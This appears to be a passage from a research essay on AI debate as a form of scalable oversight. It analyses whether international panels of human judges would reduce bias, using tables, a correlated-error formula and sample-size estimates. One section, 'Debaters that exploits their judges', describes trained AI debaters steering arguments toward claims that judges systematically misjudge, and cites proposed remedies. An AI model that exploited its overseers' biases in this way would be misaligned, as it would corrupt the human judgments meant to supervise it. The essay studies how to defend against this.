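| Carro and colleagues | Native English speakers | Claude Opus 4.5 |
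| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Prolific users with high approval ratings | GPT-3.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | English-speaking freelancers in Britain | GPT-4 |

That sample may well have been international, since native English speakers live in the United States, Britain, Australia and many other places. But the researchers report accuracy by what people believed, not by where they lived. Their review of earlier debate experiments describes how the experiments differed in what the debaters could read, how many AIs took part and whether the debaters chose their own side, but it mentions no comparison of judges by country.

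The results in the table don't allow a fair comparison between the American judges and the British freelancers. The Americans assessed claims about COVID-19, while the British freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban without seeing a debate. Any difference between the two groups could come from the topic, the AI or the method.

The closest thing to an international comparison is a set of persuasion experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which AI chatbots tried to change how voters in the United States, Canada and Poland viewed election candidates. The chatbots changed voters' views more in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The voters were considering different candidates in different elections, so this doesn't show that Canadians and Poles are easier to persuade in general. The method was also closer to consultancy than to debate, since each chatbot argued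 for one candidate and had no opponent.

Persuading people about a candidate is different from helping them judge a fact, because there is no correct answer to how much they should like a candidate. A ten-point change of opinion therefore makes them neither more nor less accurate. Even when there is a right answer, people can change their minds often without getting closer to it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 43% of judges changed their answer after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy, while only 25% changed it after debate and accuracy rose by 16 points. If judges in one country change their minds more readily than judges in another, their verdicts will improve more only when true arguments persuade them more often than false ones do.

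## What an international judge pool would change

No debate experiment has compared judges from different countries, so any forecast about an international pool has to start from other evidence. The Swedish experiment in *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) is useful because it tested two groups with opposite leanings on both versions of the same question. Its participants read a table and heard no arguments from an AI, so the calculations below illustrate the effect of combining judges who lean different ways but don't predict the result of a real debate.

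### Mixing two kinds of judge

Suppose an experimenter hires judges who are right as often as those Swedes were. The judges decide whether crime rose or fell in communities that took in refugees, and the correct answer is "rose" in half the cases and "fell" in the other half.

| Judges | Right when crime rose | Right when crime fell | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nationally oriented | 69.3% | 42.1% | 55.7% | 27.2 points |
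| All globally oriented | 50.5% | 62.1% | 56.3% | −11.6 points |
| Half of each | 59.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 7.8 points |

Average accuracy is nearly the same in all three pools, so an experimenter who looked only at that column would see no reason to care who the judges were. But the gap between the two versions shrinks from 27.2 points to 7.8 when globally oriented judges replace half of the nationally oriented ones. The judges in the mixed pool are no less biased, since the congeniality effect is still about 19 points, but the two groups' mistakes mostly cancel out. They don't cancel completely because the nationally oriented judges have a wider gap than the globally oriented judges, whose gap runs in the opposite direction.

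The gap matters more if developers use the verdicts to train an AI, rewarding it for each debate it wins. With nationally oriented judges, a debater that falsely argued that crime had risen would win 57.9% of the time, so training would reward the false answer more often than the true one. With the mixed pool, it would win 47.9% of the time, and training would reward the true answer slightly more often.

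Majority voting increases the contrast. If 101 nationally oriented judges voted independently on the version in which crime fell, the majority would be right only about 5% of the time. An evenly mixed panel of the same size would be right about two-thirds of the time. With larger panels, these figures would approach 0% and 100%. Both panels would get the other version right.

The mixed panel's advantage is fragile because 52.1% is so close to 50%. The panel would need about 1,500 independent judges for its majority to be right 95% of the time. The estimate also has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true figure could be below 50%, in which case a larger panel would do worse. A panel of only globally oriented judges would also be above 50% on both versions, but by only half a point on one of them.

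A panel can be mixed without foreign judges. In Lind and colleagues' sample, about as many people leaned towards identifying as a world citizen as towards identifying as a Swede, so an ordinary group of Swedes is almost evenly mixed on this question. In this example, a very large panel gets both versions right as long as fewer than about 60% of its members are nationally oriented. Recruiting abroad helps when judges at home mostly lean one way and people elsewhere lean the other way or not at all. A pool from ten countries could still be lopsided if the people who sign up for online studies in all ten are mostly globally oriented.

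### Mistakes that judges share

The voting figures assume that judges make mistakes independently. That is unlikely in a debate, where all the judges read the same words and a misleading argument that fools one will probably fool others.

Suppose each of K judges is right with probability p, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r across many debates of the same kind. The variance of the share of judges who are right is then

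p(1 − p)/K × [1 + (K − 1)r]

If r is zero, the part in square brackets equals 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below p(1 − p) × r, however many judges vote. A panel of K judges then has the same variance as a panel of only K/[1 + (K − 1)r] independent judges. The table gives this number for three correlations.

| Judges on the panel | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
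| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Even a modest correlation between judges removes most of the benefit of a large panel. A panel of a thousand independent judges from the mixed pool would be right about 91% of the time on the version in which crime fell. With a correlation of 0.1, that would drop to roughly 55%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports such correlations among AI judges, from 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark and from 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. At 0.95, a jury of any size is worth about one judge. Predictions of jury accuracy were off by about 8 points on that benchmark and 9 on another when they assumed independence, but by less than 1 point when they used the measured correlation. Mixing models from different developers did not make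 the errors independent.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every possible jury of three from the five best of 16 small AI judges. Majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. Three judges who were each right 89% of the time and erred independently would have reached about 97%, so these models must have made largely the same mistakes.

People differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so human judges' errors are presumably less correlated. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds work on debate, don't expect those errors to be independent. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, describes human judges' biases as highly correlated across judges and over time. It gives no figure, and the actual correlation among human debate judges is unknown.

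An international pool could lower the average correlation between judges' errors even if none of the judges were neutral. Suppose, as plausible numbers, that two judges' errors correlate at 0.2 if they come from the same country and at 0.05 if they don't. A very large panel from one country is then worth 5 independent judges (1/0.2). If half the panel comes from a second country, the average correlation falls to 0.125 and the panel is worth 8. With ten countries equally represented, it is worth about 15, and adding more countries could not raise it above 20.

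The 0.05 stands for mistakes that people make everywhere. Some of the largest errors in the table experiments had little to do with group loyalty. Most of Maguire and colleagues' American participants misread the dry cough table when it contradicted what they believed about COVID-19. Canadians or Indians who had followed similar news might have done just as badly. Foreign judges can offset mistakes peculiar to American politics, but not a false belief that most of the world holds.

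### Debaters that exploit their judges

Correlated errors are more dangerous in debate than in an ordinary poll because training could teach an AI to look for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, explains that asking more people can remove random error but not systematic error. Even if judges are right about 99% of the questions that people normally ask, trained debaters could steer the argument towards the other 1%.

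If all the judges are American, a debater can win by finding a claim that most Americans misjudge. With judges from many countries, the debater needs a claim that most of the pool misjudges, and there are probably fewer of those. Carro and colleagues describe a similar theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. The argument applies to any judges whose mistakes differ, and nationality is only one possible source of difference. Age, profession or party might work as well, and would be easier to vary within one country.

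A debater that knew a judge's country could still exploit the weaknesses of judges from that country. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but did not reveal them to the debaters, and an international experiment should likewise hide judges' countries.

The AISI post proposes a remedy that doesn't change the judge pool. One debater defends a claim and the other attacks it, and the attacker may overrule the judges on a small fraction of questions. The defender can then win only with an argument that holds up even if the judges are wrong on those questions. This doesn't require knowing where the mistakes are, but someone has to choose the size of the fraction, and a commenter objected that there is no way to check it when nobody knows the answers. For political bias, researchers already have some idea which questions cause trouble, so choosing the judges carefully may be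 more practical.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda leaves open whether developers could improve AI training by pooling several judges' verdicts, letting judges discuss them first, or giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated judges. Participants in Carro and colleagues' debates were more accurate when they were confident. They were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time in the 28% of cases where they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

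Weighting judges' votes by confidence could go wrong in an international pool. If people in one country tend to report a confidence of 90 where equally accurate people in another report 70, the first country's votes will count for more than they should. An experimenter could ask everyone practice questions with known answers, then base the weights on how accurate people in each country are at each level of confidence.

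Judges from different countries may disagree because their values differ, not only because some of them are mistaken. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI. Judges from several countries may help to find the right answer to a factual question, such as whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. But whether a government should make people wear masks depends partly on values, and *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that these vary greatly between cultures. A majority vote on that question would mostly reflect which countries supplied the most judges. Cancelling out mistakes is therefore not a reason to consult many countries about values, though there may be other good reasons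 to do so.

### Do outsiders make better judges?

Judges from other countries may have no stake in an American dispute. A nurse in Kerala who decides that a gun ban reduced crime will lose no friends over it, and may never have thought about the question before. Recchia and colleagues say that a judge would ideally begin with neutral prior beliefs and not know which answer the AI favors. People with neutral beliefs about gun control are probably easier to find in India than in the United States.

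But people who have no opinion about a dispute often know little about it. If a debater misdescribes how American states license handguns, an American judge has some chance of noticing, while the nurse has to rely on the other debater to object. Losing that background knowledge can reduce accuracy more than removing the bias improves it. Suppose American judges are right 75% of the time when the true answer suits their side and 60% when it doesn't, while outsiders are right 55% of the time either way. The outsiders are unbiased but less accurate in both cases. Accuracy on the answers a pool finds least welcome is therefore a better guide to choosing a pool than a low congeniality effect. On that measure, the mixed Swedish pool (52.1%) is slightly better than the globally oriented one (50.5%) and clearly better than the nationally oriented one (42.1%).

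Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help, and the results hint at how uninformed judges behave. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. Outsiders would know the answer less often. In a debate they can't accept both sides, so they may believe whichever debater sounds more confident.

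There are also few outsiders to recruit on some topics. Immigration divides people in much of Europe, including Sweden and Britain, so replacing American judges with British ones would exchange one set of loyalties for another. *The role of personality, authoritarianism and cognition* reports a British version of the table task, about skin cream and immigration. How people intended to vote in the 2016 referendum made no clear difference on skin cream. On immigration, Remain voters' odds of answering correctly were about 39% higher than Leave voters', which is about 8 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. This gives a reason to doubt that British judges would be neutral, but the result is shaky because the statistical model as a whole just missed significance. A difference in overall accuracy also isn't a congeniality effect.

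Climate change may be a better topic for an international pool. Right-wing Americans are more skeptical of it than left-wing Americans, while in India the right is slightly less skeptical than the left. A pool drawn equally from the right in both countries would be less one-sided than a pool of right-wing Americans.

Language is a practical obstacle to an international judge pool. Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English, a rule that would exclude almost everyone in India or Sweden. Accepting all fluent speakers would widen the pool, but they probably have more education than their neighbors and read more foreign news, so they may already have picked up American opinions about American disputes. Even requirements that seem harmless can change a sample a great deal. Badrinathan's smartphone rule in Bihar produced a sample that was almost entirely male. Translating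 the debates would reach more typical people, but an argument may lose or gain force in translation, and researchers would have to check that their survey questions still measured the same thing.

### Designing the comparison

An experimenter who only records each judge's country will learn little, because people within a country disagree. The experimenter should also ask judges, before the debate, how likely they think each answer is and which side they take in the local division that matters for that topic. In Sweden, *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) paired each table of data on a political topic with its own question about identity. One question split the sample 51 to 49 and the other 47 to 53, so both gave groups large enough to compare. In India the question might be about religion or support for the BJP, and in Britain about Leave and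 Remain.

Judges from every country should also see debates on every country's disputes. The invented congeniality effects below illustrate why, with judges grouped by what they believed before the debate.

| | American dispute | Indian dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American judges | 15 points | 3 points |
| Indian judges | 2 points | 12 points |

An experimenter who used only the American dispute would conclude that Americans are 13 points more biased, while one who used only the Indian dispute would conclude that Indians are 9 points more biased. Using both disputes would show that each country's judges are biased mainly about their own country's disputes. The experimenter could then assign each debate to judges from outside the country concerned, provided they were accurate enough.

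An international study should test several disputes in each country, because any single one may be unusual. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, and an international study should have about that much variety. Judges in every country should read the same transcripts, and the true answers should suit each side of a dispute about equally often. A consultancy condition would show whether judges in different countries respond differently to debate in particular or to AI arguments in general.

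Researchers should then report accuracy separately for each country, and within each country for welcome and unwelcome answers. This takes almost no extra work, and even studies that aren't about nationality could do it. A single debate experiment is usually too small to support conclusions about countries, but researchers could combine figures from several experiments if they were reported in the same form.

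### How many judgments it would take

To compare congeniality effects in two countries, an experimenter needs four groups of judgments, or cells: welcome and unwelcome answers in each country. The difference between the countries is

(welcome − unwelcome in country A) − (welcome − unwelcome in country B)

When accuracy is near 50%, the variance of the accuracy in a cell of n independent judgments is 0.25/n. The comparison involves four cells, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, and its standard error is 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with the usual 5% test, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Therefore

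n = (2.8 / difference)²

Detecting a 10-point difference between two countries' congeniality effects takes (2.8/0.10)² = 784 judgments per cell, or 3,136 in all. Detecting a 19-point difference, which would occur if one country had the Swedish effect and the other had none, takes about 217 per cell, or about 870 in all. Detecting a 10-point effect within one country takes only 784 judgments in all, a quarter of the number needed to detect a difference of the same size between two countries.

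Existing debate experiments are much too small for this. The 92 judgments in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, divided among four cells, would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 58 points or more. When planning their study, they calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between session type and judges' prior beliefs. That is a standard way to plan an experiment, but in a comparison of two countries with accuracy near 50%, a "medium" interaction by the same definition would be a 50-point difference between the countries' congeniality effects. No experiment in the table so far gives a reason to expect a difference that large.

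An experimenter can recruit fewer judges by having each one assess several debates. Recchia and colleagues gave 48 questions to each of 106 people, and estimated by simulation that this would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points in one of two groups. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so the formula for correlated errors applies again. If each person judges eight debates and the errors in one person's judgments correlate at 0.1, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, from 3,136 to about 5,330. That takes about 670 people, compared with 3,136 if each person judged one debate. The true number could be smaller if each judge sees equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome answers, because each judge is then compared with themselves and differences in general ability cancel out.

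Repeated judging also has a drawback, since people may get better with practice or start to recognize the debaters' tricks. But the debates can be short. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, so a debate with three turns per side was at most about 600 words. If reading a debate and answering the questions takes ten minutes, 5,330 judgments would take about 890 hours. A third country would add about half that.
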